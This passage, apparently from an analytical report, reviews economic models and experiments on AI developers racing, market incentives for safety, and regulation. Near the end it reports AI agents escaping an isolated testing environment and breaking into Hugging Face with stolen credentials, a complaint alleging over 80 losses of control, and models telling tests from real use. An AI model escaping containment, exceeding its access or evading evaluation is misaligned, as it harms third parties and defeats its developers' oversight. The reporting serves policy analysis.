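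A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its rival can win by choosing anything below 0.2. The rival would then have up to a nearly 20% chance of success, whereas losing would give it nothing. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to 0.3, where the rival could at best tie by taking no precautions. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so halving the enmity here would double its safety to 0.6.

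The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Risk usually rises with the number of competing teams. A team that cuts its precautions suffers for it only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. The leading team's average lead also shrinks as more teams compete. Information about rivals' progress can raise the risk too, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut its precautions sharply.

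Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This is because only teams with low capability take risks, and such a team rarely wins against four others.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

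*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

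The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from building AGI. Above that size, firms keep racing even though each expects building AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

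Suppose AGI would be worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, a disaster would mean a loss of 200 for every firm, and the chance of disaster is 40% whoever builds it. The firm that builds AGI can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A firm that stays out while a rival builds it can expect −0.4 × 200 = −80. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give it 0, but if someone is going to build it, each firm would rather build it itself.

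In this model, giving each firm more computing power and money always brings AGI forward. Below the critical market size, it also lowers the chance of disaster, but above that size it raises it. When there are few firms, they can use the extra resources for safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power could make a concentrated industry less safe.

The prospect of a worse disaster doesn't necessarily stop firms from racing. If every firm in the example lost 2,000 in a disaster, a winner could expect −740 and a firm that stayed out −800, so racing would still be better by 60. The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a firm races or stays out, so its size doesn't affect the choice. Tan (2026) calls this the "cancellation effect" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan concludes that firms may deploy AGI even when they expect to lose by doing so, and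 that earlier, smaller disasters won't deter them.

The conclusion depends on the chance of disaster being the same whatever the firm does. Suppose instead that a firm that stays out makes the race less intense and lowers the chance from 40% to 30%. If a disaster costs 200, staying out gives −60 and racing gives −20, so the firm still races. If a disaster costs 2,000, staying out gives −600 and racing gives −740, so the firm stays out. A large enough disaster therefore deters a firm that believes its own restraint would make one less likely. Tan contrasts the cancellation effect with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's assume that the rival is already accelerating.

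### When two rivals can hold each other back

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. They ask when such firms would keep to a safe pace for the sake of profit alone. Their model works as follows:

1. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed.
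2. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.
3. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either is above it, disaster can strike at any moment. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters occur, depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold.
4. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
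5. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink as its rival's capability grows, at a smaller rate β.

The firms can both race at full speed forever, or they can pace. Pacing means that both rise with the safety threshold at speed g, which carries no risk. If one firm is ahead when they start pacing, it may wait for the other to catch up.

In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In a simple case, the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, and α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, in arbitrary units.

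| Hazard | General condition | Which of the two is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms earn more by racing, so there is no developer gap for pacing to close, though the society gap may still be large.

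The upper limit is what a leading firm gives up by slowing to the threshold while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard exceeds this limit, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the rival never does, so permanent racing can't be an equilibrium.

Between the limits, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. At a hazard of 0.9, with future profits discounted at a rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing 0.34. Both prefer to pace, and the threat of a permanent race can keep them pacing. But a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too, because it would lose its lead by slowing down and gain only a short period of safety. The developer gap in this case comes from mistrust, as it did in the weakest-link example.

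Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a hazard of 0.6 no longer supports permanent racing. A greater hazard also favours pacing, contrary to Tan's result, because a firm here can affect the risk by changing its speed. Patience does too when the hazard grows with distance, because a patient firm cares more about the greater danger later in the race.

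### Why hidden capabilities make restraint harder

AI developers often use a model internally before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it. The rival first sees the capability when it is deployed, so a firm that secretly starts racing can build up a lead throughout the delay. Once the rival finds out and starts racing too, it can't close the gap because both firms are moving at full speed.

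The firm therefore compares the profits from pacing with those from a secret head start followed by an open race. At a hazard of 0.9, the formula implies that firms can sustain pacing with delays of up to about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, where racing is less dangerous, the maximum delay is only about 0.09. At a hazard above the upper threshold of 1, firms can sustain pacing with any delay.

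Openness therefore helps in this model, while more information raises the risk in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose only once and take less care when they learn that the race is close. Firms that can react to each other can also use the information to spot a broken agreement and respond before the cheat gains much. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to reduce risk if the developers already have an agreement to protect.

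### How much of the race comes from the prize

Neither of these models estimates how long a race might last. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario with three developers during a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to customers.

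Delay has a benefit and a cost in this model. It gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of exposure to the AI systems that already exist. Developers have three reasons not to accept another month of delay:

| Reason for speed | Cut in cumulative hazard needed to make up for it |
|---|---|
| The developer gets its profits later | 0.25% |
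| The developer counts only its own losses from a catastrophe | 0.50% |
| The developer is less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership | 7.5% |
| **Total** | **8.3%** |

Cumulative hazard adds up the risk over the whole takeoff, and 1% here means a fall of 0.01. Gan calls the reason in the second row the hazard externality. A catastrophe at one developer would wipe out the value of all three, but the developer that takes the risk ignores the losses to the other two. The third row is large because getting there first improves a developer's chance of the prize. This lowers the others' chances, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from this part of the race.

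A common rule that set the same research share for everyone would leave only the first reason, since the prize would still go to one of them and a uniform delay wouldn't change anyone's odds. Gan calculates what would happen if the rule maximised the developers' joint profit:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
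| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The unlimited rule comes close to a ban on capability research. Takeoff still ends after 69 months because the developers' computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. The drop from 75% to 5.8% measures the developer gap in this scenario. The best takeoff for society could be slower still, since the calculation leaves out losses to everyone else. But it also leaves out what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner.

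Gan also estimates how much of the drop is due to the contest for the prize. Removing only the contest would lower the chance of catastrophe to 12%, achieving 91% of the drop under the common rule. If developers already took full account of the hazard they created, the chance would start at 33%, and removing the contest would account for 39% of the drop. The average of these two shares is 65%. The contest and the hazard externality make each other worse, so neither alone would produce such a fast race.

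### One developer's restraint

In Gan's scenario, if one developer cuts its research to 0.06% and the other two are free to choose their own levels, those two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the one the common rule would achieve. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't hold in the model, because each would gain by speeding up again.

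Rivals might even speed up when one developer slows down. With three developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by going faster if the prize is worth less than three times what each developer would have at the end without it, and by slowing down if it is worth more. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times as much. The direction of the response can therefore depend on the size of the prize, which nobody knows in advance. In a more hopeful model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety leads its rivals to slow down, which can leave every firm better off.

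### Open source and the White House accord

Gan finds that open source could slow developers to the same pace as the common rule, provided every developer published its capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, so there would be no contest to win. The hazard externality would also disappear, because each developer's research would advance all of them together, and each would therefore weigh all the added hazard against the benefit of arriving sooner.

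Gan recognises that actual publication falls short of this. Developers release findings late and keep some private, which brings back part of the contest, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The model also covers only catastrophes caused by AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It leaves out the risk that criminals will use published work to build weapons, which is one of the main objections to openness. The result shows that secrecy helps drive the race, but not that publishing everything would make the world safer.

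Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model the developers have as much to gain from racing as before. The audits might still get them to spend more on safety. If every developer raised safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Part of the benefit would be lost because the developers would race faster, spending all of their remaining computing power on capability research. If they spent the same share on safety and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

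This argument concerns incentives and doesn't assess the accord. The model leaves out how well the audits work, and it can't account for an audit that persuades a company to delay a particular AI system.

### What Gan's numbers assume

Gan took two of the model's inputs, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and then calculated how strongly the prize must depend on speed for them to do so. The model therefore shows what could explain a race of that speed, but it doesn't show that such a race will happen.

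Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe in a race. A common rule then reduces the chance to 3.8%, so the gap between racing and the rule is 21 percentage points, down from 69 in the original calculation. The contest's average share of that gap falls from 65% to 44%, which makes the hazard externality the larger part. Gan reports that AI researchers' median survey estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, although these don't assume a full-speed takeoff. In the model, no strength of contest would lead developers to spend exactly half their computing power on research if the chance of catastrophe in a race is below about 11.8% or if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

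The case for slowing down also depends on what safety researchers learn in the extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to the risk, and developers wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. If safety research were twice as productive as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 44% with racing and 3.5% with a common rule.

### How people behave in a race

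*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. 340 people, recruited online, completed the experiment in pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

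The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared it. But winners could suffer a setback that cost them everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90% if they had chosen it in every round.

| Maximum risk | Share of choices that were Unsafe, from the second round on |
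|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants did choose Unsafe more often at 10% than at the higher levels, but the researchers added the 10% version later.

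The prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice would carry only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player's expected earnings would rise to about 99 units.

Participants' choices seemed to depend more on what their rival had just done. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had just chosen Safe, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the relationship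 was slightly reversed. The researchers found all these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

The game also differs from an AI race because the risk from unsafe development falls only on the player who takes it, as in the earlier model it is based on, *To regulate or not* (2019). The experiment therefore can't show how people respond to the hazard externality. Players who finished behind faced no setback at all, so anyone who expected to lose risked little by choosing Unsafe. In reality, a developer in second place can still cause an accident. And since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much more safely they would have played without one.

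### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared the human participants with seven language models that played the same game. Each model produced 60 sequences of choices. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
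| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but played differently. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of people's choices, while nothing the researchers measured predicted this model's choices well. People's play also varied more. Human sequences appeared in all 11 of the common patterns the researchers identified, whereas every Claude Opus 5 sequence fitted one of two.

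The wording of the prompt could affect a model's choices more than the game does. Among the models tested this way, telling the model to act as a bold executive instead of a very cautious one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model can also play without understanding the position. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

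The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time, so neither became steadily less safe with more players. But the payments also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of whether competition increases risk. These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for company executives in simulated races.

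### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

| Model | Number of firms | Advantage of being ahead | How much safety there is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any | Depends on enmity between teams | Each team chooses once |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any | A very valuable prize | Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two | Higher profits that continue until a disaster | A threshold rises at a fixed speed |
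| Gan | Three, with tests of two to five | Better odds of a prize worth half the industry's final value | Safety gets a fixed share of computing power |

All four models assume that a disaster hurts every firm, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume it hurts them all equally. Competition can lead to risk-taking even without assuming shared harm. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is still 33% when developers take full account of the hazard they create, compared with 5.8% under the common rule. Participants in the experiment also took risks that threatened only their own earnings.

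The advantage of being ahead matters more. Developers would have much less reason to neglect safety if they could all prosper together. If the contest in Gan's main scenario depended half as strongly on speed, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 49%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is a range of hazards in which firms might race even though both prefer to pace. That range narrows as a rival's progress does less damage to profits, and it would vanish if the rival's progress did no damage.

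In most of the models, but not all, more firms bring more risk. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If each new developer adds its own hazard, individual developers may do less capability research as the industry grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated. The exception is a case in *Racing to the Precipice* where extra teams make a careless winner less likely. None of this shows that a monopoly would be best for society, since a single developer would leave the society gap open and could charge customers more.

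The fixed supply of safety in the last two models is harder to defend. Real developers can move money into safety, and more capable AI might speed up safety research. Gan's developers would put more computing power into safety if the model allowed it, because they earn nothing from serving customers in the model. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can't buy safety at all, so they can only be careful by going slowly.

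### What researchers could measure

The value of a lead should be the easiest of these quantities to estimate. Gan's main scenario implies that arriving six months before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize by about 1.6. Researchers could measure how many customers switch when a competitor releases a better model, and how many return when their old supplier catches up. If most return quickly, a lead is worth less than Gan assumes, and the pressure to race is weaker.

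Developers' own records would provide a more direct test. If competition leads developers to neglect safety, the records should show them shortening tests or moving computing power out of safety research after a rival announces a strong model. Companies rarely publish the dates and budgets an outside researcher would need, and the researcher would also have to separate the effect of the rival's announcement from changes the developer had already planned. The same records would show how long developers use models internally before release, which determines how large a secret lead they could build.

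New experiments could fill other gaps at little cost. Researchers could have some participants develop technology alone and others compete against one, two or four rivals, while keeping the payments comparable. A setback could wipe out everyone's earnings in some games and only the earnings of the player who caused it in others. Comparing these games would show how much risk people take because someone else bears part of the loss. Gan's results depend most on the chance of an AI catastrophe, which such games can't measure.

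## When profit rewards safety

In the race models, a developer that spends more on safety falls behind. But companies also lose money by selling dangerous products. If an AI system deletes a customer's files, the customer may cancel her subscription and warn others, so the developer has a commercial reason to prevent such failures. How much safety markets can supply this way depends on who suffers the harm and whether they can tell who caused it.

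### The case for the market

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper by three OpenAI researchers, presents an early version of this case but warns that the incentives may be too weak for AI. Buyers who can judge how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. In a well-functioning market where companies and buyers have perfect information, companies should invest the right amount in safety. Reputation strengthens the incentive, because a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years could lose more than a single sale if its product causes an accident.

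Companies also need skilled staff, who are scarce. The paper notes that employees of technology companies had already shown concern for the social effects of their work, so a careless developer may find it harder to hire and keep them. Motives other than profit, such as not wanting to hurt people, nearly always favour more care. The paper therefore treats a purely profit-seeking company as a worst case, and warns that expecting companies to care only about profit could help make them behave that way.

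A disaster would hurt the whole industry as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption. This gives every developer some reason to prevent accidents, but the developer gap remains because each can leave prevention to its rivals.

The pressure to hurry may also be weaker than the race models assume. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn more about what customers want before committing. The 2019 paper cites work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If so, a developer loses less by taking its time over safety.

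Profit can reward safety, though often with the law's help. Drug companies, for example, also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. The most plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that regulation, liability and market forces have together made unsafe products expensive for established industries.

### Why competing clients may pay for more safety

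Competition can even increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. These clients might be travel agencies that use the model as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can make such errors rarer by paying for more safety training. They act in this order:

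1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do on its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

In the main version of the model, errors cost the provider nothing directly. The provider still invests in safety because the agencies will pay more for a safer AI model.

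When an agency makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall, which also helps it win business from other agencies. Those agencies lose the business it wins, so this second gain adds little to the industry's total profit. Each agency still counts both gains in full, so together they spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

The size of the effect depends on how similar the agencies' services are, which Tsoy measures from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). Suppose there are four agencies, and doubling the amount of safety training halves the cost of errors. If the level of safety training that maximises industry profit is set at 100, Tsoy's formulas give:

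| Similarity of services | Best for industry profit | What competing agencies choose | Best for industry and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 141 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 173 | 164 |

At a similarity of 0.5, competition pushes the agencies past the level that is best for them and almost to the level that is best for agencies and customers together. At 0.8, they exceed both levels. The last column doesn't show the best level for society, because it counts only what customers gain from the services they buy, not any direct harm that errors do to them. More competition doesn't always increase safety, because adding agencies reduces each one's profit, and with it how much each gains from safety training.

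The provider may invest too little in training that benefits every agency, because it pays the full cost but recovers only part of the saving. Suppose some extra training would cost the provider 3 and save each of the four agencies 1. Together, the five companies would gain 1. But the agencies negotiate their fees after the provider has paid for the training, and if each negotiation splits the saving equally, the provider gets back only 2, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by paying for it jointly, but each bargains alone.

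This shortfall doesn't necessarily make the chatbots less safe. If the agencies already do some training of their own, they make up for what the provider leaves undone, but the four agencies then each pay for work the provider could have done once.

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. It also assumes that safety training doesn't make the model less useful. Tsoy expects fees to fall and investment in safety to stay the same when there are several providers. This extension includes no prize for being first, so its result is compatible with the race models. Competition raises spending on safety when a safer product wins customers, and lowers it when there is a prize for being first and other people bear much of the risk.

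### When a weak rule lowers safety

An AI provider may invest less in safety if it knows that its client has to make up the difference. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a provider whose client, a specialist company, adapts the provider's model for a particular use. The two first agree how to share the revenue. The provider then invests in safety, and the specialist adds to that investment. Customers pay more for a safer product.

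Suppose the companies split the revenue equally, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Rule | Added by provider | Added by specialist | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Finished product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
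| Provider must reach 0.5 and finished product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the provider does, so a provider that did nothing would share the revenue from a much less safe product. A rule that requires the finished product to reach 0.4 removes this deterrent, even though the companies were already reaching 0.5. The specialist must now bring the product to 0.4 from any starting point, and it still makes a small profit by doing so. The provider can therefore stop investing and earn slightly more than before, while the product becomes less safe.

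Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version of their model, for any revenue split between the two companies, some weak rule that applies only to the specialist will backfire. A rule that requires at least the existing level of safety can't backfire in this way.

Rules for both companies can make everyone better off. In the last row of the table, the product is twice as safe and both companies earn more. The companies couldn't have achieved this just by promising to, because once the provider had added 0.5, the specialist would have gained by adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

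In Tsoy's model, safety rules do not backfire. A rule below the level of safety the agencies already reach has no effect, and a stricter rule increases safety unless it makes AI so expensive that companies give it up. Tsoy attributes the difference to the way Laufer and colleagues simplify costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of negotiations probably matters too. The companies in the 2025 model agree on their shares before the provider invests, so a provider that invests less keeps the same share. Tsoy's agencies negotiate after the investment and would pay less for a less safe model. Weak rules may therefore be riskier where providers and clients sign long contracts in advance.

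### Four conditions for a private reward

Both models assume that an unsafe product costs somebody in the supply chain money. Markets can be expected to reward the prevention of a particular harm if four conditions hold:

- **Visible:** people notice the harm.
- **Traceable:** they can tell whose system caused it.
- **Prompt:** it happens soon enough to affect the company's decisions.
- **Borne by customers:** the people it hurts can take their money elsewhere.

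The first three follow from Bengio and colleagues' warning that incentives are weaker when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The fourth is needed because people who are not customers cannot pressure the company by refusing to buy.

If one condition fails, most of the financial reward for safety can disappear. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million and prevents $10 million of harm. If customers suffer all of the harm, notice 80% of it and trace 90% of what they notice to the company, the company could lose about $7.2 million in refunds and sales, so it buys the safeguard. If customers suffer only a tenth of the harm, the company could lose only about $720,000, so it doesn't. This calculation is rough, since bad publicity can cost a company more than the harm itself. A company can also misjudge its own risks and spend too little on safety even when all four conditions hold.

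| | Chatbot gives a customer wrong advice | Sexual image of a third party | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible?** | Usually | Often not to the victim | Not always, even to the developer |
| **Traceable?** | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| **Prompt?** | Often | Yes | Varies |
| **Borne by customers?** | Yes | No | Mostly not |

A traveller who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about cancelling a flight will probably discover the mistake when the airline refuses her a refund, and she can show the agency the conversation. But if a chatbot wrongly tells her that a symptom is harmless, she may get a diagnosis years late and never connect the delay to the chatbot's advice.

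Customers may also keep paying for something that harms them. In a lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the Florida Attorney General alleges that they put speed to market ahead of users' safety and that ChatGPT causes behavioural addiction and cognitive harm. If so, addicted users are unlikely to cancel even though the product harms them.

When a chatbot makes sexual images of real people, the customer and the victim are different people. A safeguard makes the product worse for the customer, who wants the image, and a victim who never sees the image can't complain about it. The California Attorney General's *Consumer Protection* page cites an analysis of 20,000 images that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, generated between Christmas and New Year. More than half depicted people in minimal clothing, and some of those people appeared to be children. These may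 not all have been sexual images of real people, and Bengio and colleagues note that there is little systematic data on how common such abuse is.

Loss of control is harder to classify because its effects could range from a single break-in to a catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it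 days later.

The victim therefore saw the harm before the developer did, and a victim with weaker monitoring might have missed it. Testing may not solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

A catastrophe would hurt OpenAI's customers along with everyone else, so in one sense the fourth condition would hold. But customers can't use their purchases to correct a company after an irreversible disaster.

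Developers sometimes pay for safeguards even when these conditions fail. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most victims of such a weapon would never have bought anything from the developer, so customer demand alone is unlikely to explain the safeguards. The companies may have acted because of their staff's concerns or to avoid regulation and blame.

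### What happened to OpenAI's sales

If customers punish unsafe developers, OpenAI might have lost business after the break-in. The best public data come from Ramp, a corporate card and expense management company. Its index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as using AI if it paid for an AI product during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

On August 24, about a month after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Ramp's data showed a shift in OpenAI's favour. Data published so soon may largely reflect purchases made before the news. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) and *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026), two of Ramp's monthly updates, provide later figures.

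| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of businesses paying, October | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| Change in that share since September | None | Up 1.1 points |
| Change in spending, October | +2.1% | +0.5% |
| Change in spending, November | −6.2% | +5.5% |

Spending on OpenAI fell in November, the month California sued the company. The timing is weak evidence that customers were punishing poor safety, because spending on OpenAI had grown faster than spending on Anthropic in October, when the break-in was already public. The updates contain no analysis of safety as a reason for either change. Customers may have preferred Anthropic's products or reacted to prices, which were falling quickly across the industry. A few large buyers could also have moved the totals, because 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data provide 80% of the revenue the two developers get from that group.

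The figures for Grok are also hard to interpret. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, which sells Grok, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. The controversy over sexual images evidently didn't stop its business sales from growing, though they might have grown faster without it. Companies that buy a coding tool may also see no connection between it and the images.

Customers can punish a developer only if they have a safer alternative. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the lawsuit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". If that is right, customers who switch developers may be no safer. Even if some labs don't have the problem, customers need reliable information to tell which ones are safer.

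Researchers could learn more from purchasing contracts than from monthly sales. They could check whether buyers ask for independent security tests, and whether they pay more for a safer model with otherwise similar abilities. They could also compare businesses that depend on Hugging Face with similar businesses that don't, to see whether the first group was more likely to leave OpenAI. Because spending is concentrated, a few demanding buyers could have a large effect. But those buyers would mainly ask for protection for themselves, and other people would benefit only where the same safeguards protected them too.

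### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general is trying to impose costs on OpenAI that the market may not have imposed. His suit, filed on November 16, 2026, alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the public at large. Boone reports that the attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

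The complaint describes an externality, though it doesn't use the word. It argues that people and organisations who rely on internet-connected computers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court agrees and takes away the profits, careless testing will become more expensive even if no customers leave.

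These are allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out. The company says that since the break-in it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. It may have done so to reassure customers, in response to the attorney general's subpoenas, or because its staff were worried, and the order of events can't show which.

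### What developers spend on safety

Sales data show at most whether customers reward safety, not how much safety developers supply. Measuring the supply would require spending figures, but companies rarely publish budgets that outsiders can compare. In Gan's race model, the 5% of computing power that goes to safety research is an assumption.

Any figure would also depend on what counts as safety. Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees:

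| What counts as safety work | Employees | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing loss of control and other catastrophes | 100 | 2.5% |
| The above, plus security and safeguards against misuse | 400 | 10% |
| The above, plus reliability and everyday errors | 1,000 | 25% |

In this invented example, one company could truthfully report a share of either 2.5% or 25%. Tsoy's model mostly concerns work counted only in the last row, such as training a chatbot not to give unqualified advice. This is also the work customers are most likely to pay for, so commercial success could raise the broadest figure without changing the narrowest.

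Measuring safety effort by computing power or publications instead of staff could again give a different result. A small team that runs tests on large models may use more computing power than a much larger team that writes policies. A developer that publishes its safety research will look more committed than one that does the same work in secret, and some of the work published as safety research also makes models more capable.

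The definition also matters for public targets. Under a broad enough definition, the developer in the table would already be most of the way to the one-third target in a version of the Venice scientists' statement, mainly because of work that its customers pay for.

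## Whether companies' voluntary commitments hold

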